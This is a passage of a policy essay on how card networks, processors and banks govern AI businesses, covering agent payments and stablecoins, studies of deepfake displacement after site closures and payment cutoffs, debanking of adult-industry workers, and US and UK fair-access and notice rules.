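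A ChatGPT Wallet user could ask her agent to buy the novel from the publisher's own site, where the token should work like any other card number. It is unclear whether OpenAI would allow this. Its merchant rules cover product listings and participation in its shopping features, but they predate the wallet and don't mention it. Even if OpenAI allowed the purchase, the publisher's fraud software could reject the agent, or the user's bank could decline the payment because of the publisher's merchant category code.

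Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* says that three major networks have announced frameworks for purchases by AI agents, and that details may change as the networks release more guidance. For now, the publisher has to assume the ordinary card rules apply.

#### When one company copies another's list

OpenAI also excludes some merchants for reasons other than indecency. Under the heading "Payment-network restricted businesses and products", it lists identity-theft monitoring, debt relief, bail bonds, charter flights and cruise tickets. It says payment networks and financial partners commonly restrict these trades, and cites high chargeback risk for the travel services.

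Chargebacks are a problem in travel because customers pay months ahead and the company may fail before the trip. But cruise lines take Visa and Mastercard on their own websites, so OpenAI's rule is stricter than the card networks' practice. The risk to OpenAI is also limited, since the merchant and its processor handle refunds and chargebacks under the checkout standard. OpenAI may want to spare its users bad experiences, or it may have adopted a cautious list from its payment partners.

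The overlap between these lists affects how many lawful shops can sell through an assistant. Suppose a shop needs five companies to accept it, and each accepts 90 percent of lawful shops. All five will accept about 59 percent of shops if they refuse shops for unrelated reasons, but 90 percent if they all refuse the same ones. Copied lists therefore exclude fewer businesses, but leave the excluded ones with no alternative at any stage.

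### Stablecoin payments between software agents

Agents can also pay each other without cards by using stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, released a method for this called x402 in 2025. When an agent requests something from a server, such as a weather forecast, the server replies with a price. The agent signs a transfer of its stablecoins, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) records it, and the server sends the forecast. No issuing bank, acquirer or card network takes part in the transfer.

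The method suits purchases too small for cards. An agent that buys 200 forecasts at half a cent each spends $1, but a fixed card fee of even a few cents per forecast would cost far more than that. The method is currently useful mainly for services that one program can deliver to another immediately, such as data, computing or answers from a model. An agent can't use it at a clothes shop that takes only cards.

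Stablecoins also lack some of the protections of cards. A ChatGPT Wallet user approves every purchase and can still use her card's protections in eligible disputes. A stablecoin transfer generally can't be reversed, so if the server sends a useless forecast, the buyer has to rely on the seller for a refund.

Converting between stablecoins and ordinary money still involves intermediaries. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and MoonPay Let ChatGPT Users Buy Crypto Without Leaving Chats* describes a ChatGPT app from MoonPay, a company that sells cryptocurrency. The user names a token and an amount, and the app prepares a link to MoonPay's checkout, where she pays by card, Apple Pay, Google Pay or bank transfer. Her agent might then spend the tokens without a card network, but a bank or card company had to approve her purchase of them.

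The seller has a similar problem. To pay wages in dollars, it must convert its tokens through an exchange and receive the money in a bank account, and banks have been wary of cryptocurrency businesses. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can also freeze tokens held at a particular address, so intermediaries still have some control over these payments.

MoonPay is available in ChatGPT even though OpenAI bars cryptocurrency sales from its shopping features, probably because MoonPay is an app rather than a product listing. A lawful business can thus be allowed in one part of an assistant and excluded from another.

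### Running an open-weight model

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A business that runs one on its own machines doesn't need the developer's servers, so the developer can't switch it off the way OpenAI or Anthropic can suspend an account. A company covered by Anthropic's ownership rule can use such a model, and China's own developers offer other options. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that the absence of American products such as ChatGPT from China has spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu.

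Open-weight developers can still attach conditions to their models. Stability AI's ban on sexually explicit uses of its image models limits what people do with them, and it applies to a film studio as much as to a pornography site. Stability cannot see what a user makes at home with a downloaded copy, but a public site as large as Civitai could hardly ignore the ban without being noticed. The ban therefore restricts a visible business much more than a private user.

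Independence also costs money. At $2 an hour, renting a suitable chip all month costs about $1,460, the price of 73 subscriptions at $20 each. The chip's owner is usually a cloud company, whose own terms of service may prohibit the product that the AI developer would have refused. A business that buys its own chips has to pay for them in advance and find somewhere with enough power to run them.

The publisher in Oregon could use an open-weight model to recommend its novels on its own website without needing an AI developer to approve the listings. It would still need the same specialist acquirer to process sales.

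Open-weight models may help less with buying than with selling. Card networks are starting to certify shopping agents. Mastercard explains that once an agent passes, the network adds it to a registry that merchants can check before dealing with it. Merchants then don't have to vet agents themselves, though they keep their own fraud checks. But if a small company builds a purchasing agent on a downloaded model, shops may turn the agent away until a card network approves it, even for ordinary purchases such as printer paper.

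## What cutting off payment does to harmful and lawful activity

People who want payment companies to refuse certain AI services usually argue that this will reduce harm. The 47 attorneys general who wrote to Visa, Mastercard and others in 2025 had that aim. For the argument to succeed, harmful activity has to decrease both on the site that loses payment services and overall, rather than move to other sites (which researchers call displacement). The burden on lawful users also has to be acceptable.

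A refusal can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose users post 1,000 abusive images a week on a site, and 400 a week after it loses card payments. If other sites gain 500 a week as a result, the total falls by only 100. If 2,000 people also sold lawful pictures on the first site, many of them would lose income in return for 100 fewer abusive images a week.

### What happened after a large deepfake site closed

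The most careful study of displacement concerns a site whose closure is not known to have involved payment. The site, one of the largest for sexual deepfakes, shut down a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, when President Trump was expected to sign it. The site said that a "critical service provider", which it did not name, had permanently ended its service. In their map of the technologies behind AI-made intimate images, Ding and colleagues use that term for companies such as cloud hosts, which they list separately from payment processors.

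*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examined three other places where people share such images: a pornography forum, a picture-sharing site, and the adult requests board of a large anonymous message board. It counted new posts each week from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote.

The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the vote and the closure. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because websites grow and shrink for many reasons. For each deepfake section, the researchers averaged ordinary pornographic sections on the same site, weighting them so that the average closely tracked the deepfake section before the vote. Suppose an average weighted 60 percent to one section and 40 percent to another matched the deepfake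 section at 1,000 posts a week until April. If the average then rose to 1,100 and the deepfake section to 1,800, the estimated effect would be 700 extra posts a week.

The same comparison helps to show whether deepfake posting fell overall or moved to other sites. If the new law and the closure had deterred people in general, deepfake posts on the surviving sites should have matched the estimate or dropped below it. If people had moved there from the closed site, posts should have risen above the estimate.

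| Section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap from the estimate | Rank of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Forum, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Picture site, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Picture site, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Picture site, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
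| Picture site, "Celebrities" | Posts | -65 | 8th of 48 |
| Message board, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

To see how unusual each gap was, the researchers repeated the calculation for ordinary sections, as if the law and the closure had targeted them, and ranked all the sections by how sharply each broke from its earlier pattern. The forum's deepfake section had the sharpest break of the 27 sections, which would happen by luck about once in 27 times (p = 0.037). The message board had only ten usable sections, so even the top rank there would happen by luck about one time in ten.

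In a random sample of 1,000 posts that started discussions on the requests board, 86.1 percent asked for AI-made sexual images of real people.

Activity clearly did not collapse on the surviving sites, but the results are weaker evidence that people moved there from the closed one. The closed site's users had posted 48,734 items over about seven years, an average of 134 a week. The forum alone gained 737 posts a week, more than five times as many. Even if the closed site was much busier than average at the end, its former users probably account for only part of that increase.

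AI pornography may have been growing faster than other pornography in 2025 because the tools were improving. If so, the ordinary sections can't be used to estimate how the deepfake sections would have grown without the law and the closure, and the method would wrongly count the extra growth as an effect of those two events. The timing also raises doubts, because the forum's deepfake section began to outpace the ordinary sections in mid-March, around a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act and weeks before the House vote. When the researchers moved their start date to 16 March, the gap was about the same size and the break from the earlier pattern was sharper. The message board was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its first weeks after the vote are hard to interpret.

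This also wasn't much of a test of the law itself, because the data ended long before sites had to start removing reported images in May 2026.

Displacement also followed earlier bans and closures. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that the closed site had itself opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community in 2018. They also cite research on two large sex advertising sites that closed the same year, after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. The closures had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, and within months offshore sites had more advertisements and visitors. Other research has found that some bans reduce activity, at least on the platform that imposes them.

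### Civitai's new rules and the copies of its models

Civitai's case comes closer to testing the effect of payment pressure, because the site tightened its rules on 23 April 2025 partly to attract new card processors. Users started saving its models almost at once. Wang and colleagues studied an archive that lists models from many hosts and publishes no content policy. Of the models they found there that were added in April, 79 percent arrived on 24 April, all from Civitai. By May 2026 the archive still gave access to 997 models that Civitai had removed, 12 percent of all those the researchers identified there.

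The copying kept the models available, but it is not evidence of how many people still used them. A model that people must look for in an archive probably attracts fewer casual users than one displayed with a large thumbnail on Civitai.

On Civitai itself, the number of new models of the kinds that Wang and colleagues tracked fell only slightly, from 451 in April to 446 in May. But Civitai lost card payments on 22 May, so only the last ten days of the month could show any effect. The count also probably leaves out models that Civitai had deleted before the researchers collected their data in 2026, including most of those that reproduced real people.

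Users seem to have moved only some of the models of real people that Civitai banned. Ding and colleagues cite a 404 Media report that users moved more than 5,000 of them to another large host after the ban. An earlier survey had counted 33,804 such models on Civitai. If that figure was still roughly right in May 2025, the other host received about 15 percent of them. More copies surely exist in places that nobody has counted.

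Any later fall in deepfakes on Civitai would be hard to attribute to the loss of card payments, because Civitai announced its ban on depicting real people on the same day. The ban would be the more likely cause, since it removed the models people needed to make deepfakes. In that case, payment companies would have reduced harm by setting conditions, and cutting off payment afterwards might have added little.

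#### Where the makers of these models earn money

Wang and colleagues also looked at how model creators get paid, and found 1,393 links to outside services in the model descriptions. About 43 percent led to sites where creators sell memberships, images, better versions of a model or custom training, and a few led to PayPal or Alipay for donations. Cutting off a host's card account does not stop this income. Payment companies could instead act against the membership sites, which also need payment processors.

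Cutting off payment would affect many people who do nothing abusive. Only 935 of the 23,947 models in the study, or 3.9 percent, advertised the likeness of a real person. Another 1,105 involved minors in sexual contexts. Much larger groups of models offered sexualised poses or copied characters from films and games. Human checkers agreed with the study's automated labels about 90 percent of the time. The researchers did not track what happened to creators whose payment links stopped working.

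### When an undressing app withdrew its rewards

The sharpest drop in any of these studies followed a provider's decision. Medeiros and colleagues collected 78,308 posts and comments from June to November 2025 in six Reddit communities devoted to AI pornography. Of these, 3,683 mentioned a commercial undressing app, and two-thirds of those contained a referral link, which can earn the poster free credits when someone else uses it.

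One app dominated the mentions until October, when its owner changed the terms of service so that it could end its rewards programmes and delete users' credits. Mentions of the app then fell steeply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about missing credits.

The episode suggests that much of the promotion depended on rewards, so cutting off money might reduce it. But a payment company did not cause the episode, and the study counted mentions of the app rather than images made with it. Some users switched to other apps. The data end on 21 November, so they cannot show whether promotion of those apps later made up for the fall.

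The same study covers 282,154 comments on the anonymous message board, where users mentioned models and other tools more often in July and August 2025. The researchers suggest that Civitai's ban on content depicting real people may have led people to share these tools on the board instead. Their data begin on 9 June, 18 days after the ban, so there is no earlier period to compare, and the increase could also reflect a busier summer on the board.

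Medeiros and colleagues call payment processors a chokepoint and recommend stricter regulation of them. They did not test what happens when a processor refuses an app.

### Abuse that nobody pays for

Cutting off payment can only stop activity that depends on payment, and much of this activity is free. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tracked the message board's adult requests section for 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people. Users there post photographs, and others alter them without charge. The images came largely from models that anyone can download, including about 42 percent from the Stable Diffusion family. A free model called Wan accounted for two-thirds of the videos.

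About 56 percent of these items showed people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5 percent of the targets in earlier studies. The software that sorted celebrities from others was right 88 percent of the time, so the exact share is uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be an error of that kind. Many of the victims are therefore private individuals whose images were made without any sale. *(A card network has no merchant to refuse in such a case.)*

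But not everyone who wants free images gets them. On another section of the same message board, Medeiros and colleagues found replies that met only 62 of 17,702 requests for images, or 0.4 percent. Their software read only text and probably missed some replies, but the gap between requests and replies is very wide. A person who gets no reply and cannot run a model at home may turn to a commercial app. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate that the market for undressing apps is worth more than $36 million.

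Refusing payments is therefore most likely to reduce harm when the customer has no technical skill and the seller wants a profit. A teenager who uses a parent's card to buy images made from a classmate's photograph is easier to stop this way than an experienced user who can make them on his own computer. This is an inference from how the two groups get their images, since nobody has measured how either responds to a refused card.

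### Which studies observe a payment withdrawal

None of the five studies measures activity before and after a payment company withdrew.

| Study | Disruption | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro | A new law and the closure of a large site | Posts and contributors on three other sites |
| Wang and colleagues | Civitai's new rules, which it adopted partly to attract processors | Models, copies and links to outside services |
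| Medeiros and colleagues | One app's new terms; Civitai's ban on real people | Mentions of apps, models and other tools |
| Cui and colleagues | None | Images and videos that people shared without charge |
| Ding and colleagues | None | Nothing; they map technologies and their roles |

Ding and colleagues sort their 11 kinds of technology into five roles: creating images, distributing them, helping people find them, supplying infrastructure and making money. Payment processors are the only kind listed under making money. This classification shows where a refusal could have an effect but not how large the effect would be, and Ding and colleagues call for research on how intervening at one point affects the others.

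Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier research in which limits on earning money had little deterrent effect, because sites and creators found other income. One of their examples is Civitai, which announced that it would take cryptocurrency to replace its card revenue. The announcement doesn't show how much of that revenue the company recovered or what happened to the images.

### What lawful sellers lose

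No comparable survey covers lawful AI businesses. The best available guide is the experience of people who sell pornography or other sexual services, many of whom depend on the same card networks and banks as an AI pornography site would.

The Free Speech Coalition, the trade association of the US adult industry, received 600 survey responses between December 2022 and April 2023 from people who earned money in the industry. Of these respondents, 63 percent had lost an account with a bank or other financial company, 50 percent had been refused a loan and 55 percent had been refused insurance (Free Speech Coalition, *Survey of Financial Discrimination Against Workers in the Adult Entertainment Industry*). Nearly 40 percent had lost an account in the past year (Free Speech Coalition, *Financial Discrimination and the Adult Industry Report*), and 39 percent had lost access to a card network (Policy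 Options, 2024).

The respondents chose to take part, and people who have lost an account have more reason to answer a survey about losing accounts. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 people in an industry have lost an account. If 20 percent of those 2,000 respond, but only 3 percent of the other 8,000 do, then 62.5 percent of the 640 respondents will report a lost account, even though the true rate is 20 percent. Some loan refusals may also reflect irregular income, which lenders dislike in any trade.

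The survey is still good evidence that the problem is common enough to matter, since 63 percent of the 600 respondents is about 380 people. But it cannot show what share of the industry they represent.

Other surveys have similar limits. *Shut Down & Shut Out* (2021), from the Center for LGBTQ Economic Advancement & Research, analyses a 2019 online survey that asked sex workers about their negative experiences with banks and payment companies. The survey, run by two groups that work with sex workers, included people whose trades are illegal in most of the United States. A bank may refuse those people to avoid involvement in a crime, a reason that does not apply to lawful performers.

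Reason (2024) describes a survey in which 88.4 percent of 344 sex workers who had lost access to online platforms, including payment services, said their income fell as a result. Almost 60 percent of the sex workers who responded could not get back money that the platforms were holding. The first figure covers only people who had already been excluded, so it does not measure how often exclusion occurs.

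*Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond* (Hamilton, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "payment inoperability" for being unable to receive money, or to spend it on necessities, because the payer and the recipient don't use the same form of payment. A seller who is paid in gift cards cannot pay rent with them. If she accepts bank transfers instead, a customer may learn her legal name. In one of the paper's composite cases, a single mother nearly misses her rent because a payment app has disabled her account with her earnings still in it.

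These refusals have continued since US officials acknowledged them. Free Speech Coalition's *Adult Creators Continue to Experience Debanking* describes how DeVille, who runs a company in the adult industry, lost her accounts at Bank of America. This single case doesn't show whether closures have become rarer.

### The complaint about Mastercard's adult content standards

In August 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a coalition of sex workers' and civil liberties groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, to investigate Mastercard. The ACLU's *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) argues that the company's 2021 standards for adult content are an unfair business practice. Under the FTC's test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The ACLU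 counts creators as consumers because they pay for card processing through fees on their sales.

Its main evidence of injury is a survey by the researcher Valerie Webber, who received 117 responses between November 2021 and January 2022. Of 105 online creators, 90 percent reported at least one detrimental effect of the standards. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because, Vice reports, detrimental effects included having to collect updated identity documents, which the standards were designed to require of sites and creators. A creator who only had to do this paperwork would count the same as one who lost her account.

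More than half of the creators in the survey also had their payments interrupted, and 78 percent said the standards had affected their ability to make ends meet. Webber asked these questions in the first months of the new rules, when sites were still working out how to comply, so some of the disruption may have been temporary.

The ACLU describes several mistakes by the software that sites adopted to check content. One site told creators that its system was mistaking playing cards and "loser" hand signs for weapons. Systems also counted a performer's mirror reflection as a second person without identity documents. An AI image service that used similar software would presumably make similar mistakes and refuse harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a kitchen.

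The complaint argues persuasively that creators could not avoid the injury. Nearly every site that sells adult content takes Mastercard, so a creator who moves to another site will usually face the same standards.

How the benefits compare is much less certain. The ACLU points out that Mastercard has published no information on the effects of its standards and therefore cannot show that they help. They may still have helped, because checks on consent could have kept some abusive videos offline. Neither side has counted such videos. The ACLU also argues that creators who lose income become more vulnerable to trafficking, in which case the standards could increase the harm they are meant to reduce. This is plausible, but the complaint includes no measurements of it.

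The ACLU acknowledges that nobody outside Mastercard knows whether the company enforced the standards directly against any site. The sites may have removed lawful material as a precaution. The loss to creators is the same either way, but if the sites were acting out of caution, clearer rules might prevent much of that loss without making abuse easier.

### How to measure the overall effect

Payment companies rarely publish the date on which they drop a site, so researchers often can't compare activity before and after. When the date is known, the site has often changed its rules at about the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Processors also tend to act after a scandal, when a site's traffic may be unusually high and about to fall anyway. After a cutoff, some users move to private groups, where researchers cannot count them.

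A better study would take many sites that lost payment services on different dates and compare each with similar sites that still had them. The effect of the loss should appear at each site soon after its own date, whereas a new law or a better image model affects all the sites at once.

Suppose site A loses its processor in March and site B keeps its own until September. Between February and May, abusive uploads fall from 1,000 to 600 a week on A and rise from 1,000 to 1,100 on B. The estimated effect on A is the difference between the two changes:

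(600 - 1,000) - (1,100 - 1,000) = -500 uploads a week

To test for displacement, the researchers would also track uploads to a fixed group of other sites. If those uploads rose by 300 a week more than expected, the overall fall would be 200 a week instead of 500, and 60 percent of the apparent fall would be displacement.

Some of A's users may have moved to site B, which would distort the comparison. If they account for 50 of B's 100 extra uploads, normal growth was only 50 and the effect on A was a fall of 450. The researchers could reduce this problem by choosing comparison sites that share few users with A, such as sites in other languages. They should also avoid comparing A with sites that lost payment earlier, because activity on those may still be changing.

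The most useful cutoff dates for research would be those unrelated to any one site's conduct. For example, when Stripe added AI-generated adult content to its list of prohibited businesses in January 2024, the change applied to careful and careless sites alike. If Stripe enforced the rule soon afterwards, researchers could compare sites that used Stripe before the change with similar sites that used other processors.

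The same study could measure the cost to lawful sellers. Before the withdrawal, researchers would draw a random sample from a site's full list of sellers, rather than rely on volunteers, and record their income. They would then follow the whole sample for a year, including those who gave up, to see whether sellers recovered their income elsewhere.

Counting uploads would still miss images that people make and keep private. Reports from victims could reveal some of these, although the number of reports also rises when more people learn where to send them. Processors' records of when and why they made each withdrawal would be the hardest to obtain. The OCC got banks' internal documents for its review of debanking, so a regulator with similar powers over payment companies could probably get these records too.

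## Whether intermediaries should have to serve every lawful AI business

A fair-access duty legally requires a company to judge each customer on individual, objective risk and not to refuse a whole lawful sector. Under this duty, a card network could bar an AI image service for fraud, but not because the network dislikes AI pornography. No US federal law currently imposes this duty on card networks.

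Groups that agree on little else support a duty to serve lawful businesses. The ACLU and groups led by sex workers want regulators to stop Mastercard from restricting lawful sexual content, and the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, calls account closures financial discrimination. Republican senators and the Alliance Defending Freedom, a legal group known for opposing abortion and same-sex marriage, also want such a duty. The opponents are also a mixed group. Banks and campaigners against sexual exploitation both defend a payment company's right to refuse customers.

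### The case for a duty

1. A business that sells to consumers online can hardly do without card payments.
2. A few firms control card payments.
3. Legislatures and courts, whose decisions people can see and contest, should settle what is lawful to sell.
4. Therefore those firms should not refuse lawful sectors.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson (2026) supported the first premise in a letter to Visa, calling access to such services "essential for Americans' participation in everyday commerce". The banks disagree. In *Testimony of Paige Pidano Paridon*, Paridon (2026) told a House committee on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute that Americans have many interchangeable payment options. One is ACH, the US system for direct bank transfers, which moved $93 trillion in 2025. Credit and debit cards from the 100 largest issuers moved about $9 trillion.

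But ACH handled 35.2 billion payments that year, so the average was about $2,640. That suggests people and businesses use it more for wages, mortgages and suppliers' invoices than for $20 subscriptions. Civitai could also offer ACH only to its US customers. The site survived, so cards are not strictly essential, but few start-ups have as many loyal users to support them.

The second premise is true of card networks. Visa and Mastercard control more than 80 percent of the US credit card market according to Senator Peter Welch's *Credit Card Competition Act (CCCA) of 2026* (2026), and about 85 percent according to Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Marshall Reintroduce The Credit Card Competition Act* (2026). Adult businesses have even less choice, because American Express does not process payments on adult sites, as the ACLU pointed out in 2023. Excluding American Express, Visa and Mastercard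 have 97 percent of the volume in Visa's comparison.

The premise is much weaker for processors. Stripe has several large competitors, and a merchant it refuses can apply to one of them.

Supporters on the left and right defend the third premise in similar terms. The ACLU argues that Mastercard restricts speech that the First Amendment protects, in an area where federal law already makes producers keep records of performers' ages. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, says that progressives who failed to ban whole industries "turned to weaponizing banks as sort of a backdoor". His bill, the *Fair Access to Banking Act* (2025), would declare that banks should not act as "unelected legislators".

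An opponent can accept that legislatures decide what is lawful and still deny that intermediaries should have to serve every lawful business. A bookshop that refuses to stock a lawful novel does not overrule the legislature, because readers can buy the novel elsewhere. A card network's refusal is different only because the seller has few other ways to be paid. The third premise therefore supports a duty only for firms that meet the first two. On this reasoning, Visa and Mastercard should not refuse lawful sectors, but Stripe may.

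The argument that processors should have to serve every lawful AI business needs a further premise, for example that they all refuse the same merchants. Ferguson hints at this when he mentions "parallel conduct by other companies". This is partly true for AI pornography, since mass-market processors tend to avoid it, but specialist processors accept adult merchants at a higher price.

### The case for discretion

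1. Private firms may generally choose whom they deal with.
2. Payment firms bear fines, lawsuits and refund losses when a merchant misbehaves.
3. The law is slow to address new harms from AI.
4. Therefore payment firms must be free to refuse lawful AI businesses.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says financial institutions are "neither government actors subject to the First Amendment nor public utilities". In the Financial Services Forum's *Federal Fair Access Principles* (2025), bank trade groups likewise say that a bank should make its own business decisions, and that nobody should require a bank with no experience of aircraft to finance one.

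This freedom already has limits, since a bank may not close an account because of the customer's race or religion. Cramer adds that banks should serve the public without bias because taxpayers back them. Banks have deposit insurance and can borrow from the Federal Reserve in a crisis. His argument applies less well to Visa and Mastercard, which don't take deposits, so the case for limiting their freedom has to rest on their market power.

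Some campaigners defend this freedom only when firms use it to refuse. Melinda Tankard Reist, the director of Collective Shout, says that payment processors "have a right to determine what services they will provide", Biometric Update reports. If so, they also had a right to keep serving Steam, but her group publicly pressed them to stop processing payments for sites with games about rape and incest. NCOSE, another campaign group, welcomed the ruling that let victims sue Visa. A firm that faces lawsuits for serving a merchant but not for refusing one is not really free to choose. These campaigners want something closer to a duty to refuse, which the three premises do not support.

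The second premise is the strongest part of the case for discretion, at least for acquirers, because one penalty can wipe out decades of an acquirer's income from a small AI service, as the earlier break-even example showed. Mastercard cannot use its $200,000 penalty to justify its freedom to refuse businesses, because it set that penalty itself, but it can cite lawsuits like the one against Visa.

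Acquirers can also limit refund losses without refusing a business. Suppose 5,000 customers each pay an image site $100 upfront for a year of service. If the site closes the next day, its acquirer could owe $500,000 in chargebacks. Whatever the site sells, the acquirer can protect itself by holding the money and releasing a twelfth of it to the site each month.

Recent history supports the third premise. Stripe barred AI-generated adult content in January 2024, and Google began enforcing its ban on ads for sexually explicit synthetic content in May 2024. Congress made it a crime to publish AI-made intimate images without consent only in May 2025. Victims would have had less protection in the meantime if every payment and advertising company had waited for Congress.

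The law's slowness to address new harms is a poor reason for refusing fiction, though. Novelists wrote about incest long before anyone used AI to do it, and many legislatures have left such novels legal. A network could reasonably bar a product that poses a new harm until lawmakers have considered it, but when it bars fiction on a subject they have already considered and decided to permit, it is overruling them.

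The premises therefore support a right to refuse merchants that create real costs, and to act early against new harms with identifiable victims, but not a right to refuse for any reason. This leaves room for requiring networks to admit lawful businesses while giving acquirers considerable freedom to refuse them. But if Visa had to admit AI pornography and every acquirer declined it, the sellers still could not take Visa payments, because they need an acquirer to connect them to the network.

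### Eight remedies tested on a model-hosting site

Civitai's loss of card payments is a useful test case because its processor gave it little time and no public explanation. The table applies each remedy to a similar host, as if the remedy had been in force where that host operated.

| Remedy | Whom it binds | What it might have changed for the host |
|---|---|---|
| Federal fair-access duty | Large banks and, more weakly, card networks | It could have sued an acquirer owned by a large bank |
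| State fair-access laws | Mainly banks, with payment processors in Idaho | It might have obtained written reasons |
| Notice and reasons | Banks and payment processors | It would have had about three more months of card payments |
| Appeal | The company that made the decision | It could have contested factual mistakes |
| Removal of brand-damage rules | Card networks | It could have kept more lawful fiction |
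| Competition law | Large card issuers and card networks | It might have had another network for US credit cards |
| Protection from liability | Courts and regulators | Its processor would have had less reason to leave |
| Wider central bank access | The Federal Reserve | It might have had more choice of bank transfer services |

#### A federal fair-access duty

Cramer and 40 other Republican senators introduced the Fair Access to Banking Act in February 2025. The bill would presume that a bank with at least $10 billion in assets has enough market power to fall under the duty, though the bank could try to prove otherwise. The bank could refuse a customer only for failing "quantitative, impartial risk-based standards" it had set in advance. It would have to explain the refusal in writing and could not rely solely on reputation. A customer that sued and won would receive three times its losses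 plus legal costs.

The duty covers payment processing and has no exception for pornography, but it would not cover an independent processor that is neither a bank nor a bank's subsidiary. Nobody has named Civitai's former processor, so it is impossible to say whether Civitai could have sued it under this bill.

A bank's decision to refuse a customer would also have to be its own, not made "at the request of others". Suppose a large bank's acquiring arm drops an image site because Mastercard thinks the site harms Mastercard's brand. The site could sue the bank for triple damages, but if the bank kept the site, Mastercard could charge the bank $200,000.

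To prevent this conflict, the bill would bar card networks from restricting law-abiding customers over "political or reputational risk considerations", including through acquirers. But the penalty is only 10 percent of the value of the services involved, up to $10,000 per violation. If a network would have earned $5,000 from the site, its fine could be as low as $500. The site could not sue the network under the bill, because the right to sue covers only banks and credit unions.

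The definition of a lawful business is also a problem. Fair access covers activities "lawful under Federal law", which excludes a licensed cannabis shop in Colorado but might include an undressing app that Minnesota has banned and Congress has not. A bank may still refuse service where another law makes that necessary, but Minnesota's ban applies to whoever controls the app, so the bank might not be able to rely on the ban.

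The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026). It has far fewer sponsors than the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. A narrower bill, the FIRM Act, had left committee in both chambers. It would codify the removal of reputation risk from bank supervision, which would bind regulators but give the host no right to an account. In August, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Supporting Financial Integrity and Regulation Management (FIRM) Act* was still urging the Senate to pass it.

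#### State laws

Florida enacted the first state debanking law in May 2023. Tennessee followed in 2024 and Idaho in 2025. The Alliance Defending Freedom, whose lawyer Jeremy Tedesco calls big banks "just as threatening to freedom as Big Brother", has a model bill. LexisNexis' *Debanking Draws GOP Lawmakers' Attention* reports that the bill has been introduced 25 times in 17 states since 2024.

Spencer Fane's comparison of the Florida, Tennessee and Idaho laws shows how much an image host's rights would depend on its state. Florida and Tennessee forbid refusals based on a customer's business sector, which could include AI pornography. But Florida's law applies to financial institutions that take deposits, and Tennessee's to insurers and to financial institutions with more than $100 billion in assets. Idaho's also covers large payment processors, but it protects speech, religion, association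 and certain listed activities, such as lawful firearms and fossil fuel businesses, so an image host there would have to argue that the processor had penalised it for speech.

Customers in Idaho can demand a written explanation within 14 days, while in Tennessee the company has 30 days to answer. Florida instead requires institutions to attest every year, under penalty of perjury, that they comply.

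Banks want Congress to override these laws. The American Bankers Association asks for a single federal standard and argues that the three states are improperly supervising national banks, according to FindKnowDo's *ABA Flags State Banking Laws that Threaten Federal Preemption*. Senator Thom Tillis has drafted a bill to set one but had not formally introduced it by mid-2026. The trade groups also oppose letting customers sue, so a federal law that met their demands could leave an AI company with fewer rights than it now has in some states.

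They make one concession in their principles, accepting that fair-access requirements should apply to deposit accounts and fee-based services, and to similar accounts at firms that aren't banks. Card processing is arguably a fee-based service. But they say that no bank should have to offer a service that exceeds its "established risk appetite", so a bank could refuse AI image sites by deciding that serving them would exceed it.

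#### Notice, reasons and appeal

The United Kingdom has the most developed rules on ending a payment contract. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) requires a provider to give 90 days' notice before it ends an open-ended contract signed on or after 28 April 2026. The notice must give the reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, explain how to complain to the provider, and mention any right to go to the financial ombudsman. DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025) confirms that the rules cover online payment processors as well as banks.

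A ninety-day notice period starting with Civitai's announcement on 20 May 2025 would have kept its card payments running until 18 August instead of 22 May. Being told the reasons might have helped Civitai even more than the extra time, because it had banned several kinds of content without knowing whether the changes would be enough.

The rules have large exceptions. A provider need not give notice if it reasonably suspects that its service has been used in connection with a serious crime, or if it reasonably believes that the customer, in selling to others, has done something likely to involve an offence. The serious-crime exception does not require the customer to be the criminal, so a processor might rely on a few users' purchases even if the host argues that it only supplied a lawful tool and that its users committed any offence.

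A longer notice period could also be expensive for acquirers. The UK rules make an exception for other legal requirements, but a contract with a card network probably doesn't count as one. If Mastercard considered a host's sales damaging to its brand and charged the acquirer the daily rate of $2,500, 90 days would cost $225,000. The acquirer might respond by rejecting such hosts when they apply, which the rules allow. They require reasons for refusing a consumer a basic bank account, but not for refusing a business card processing. Larger businesses may also have agreed to waive the notice rules, as the underlying 2017 regulations allow.

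The United States has no general equivalent for business customers. Bank groups argue that giving detailed reasons could reveal proprietary methods or disrupt police investigations. That is a fair objection to some disclosures, but a weak one to telling an image host that its acquirer doesn't want pictures of celebrities. Ferguson warned Visa in a letter that refusing customers in ways "inconsistent with your terms of service" may violate the FTC Act, but payment companies' terms already give them wide discretion.

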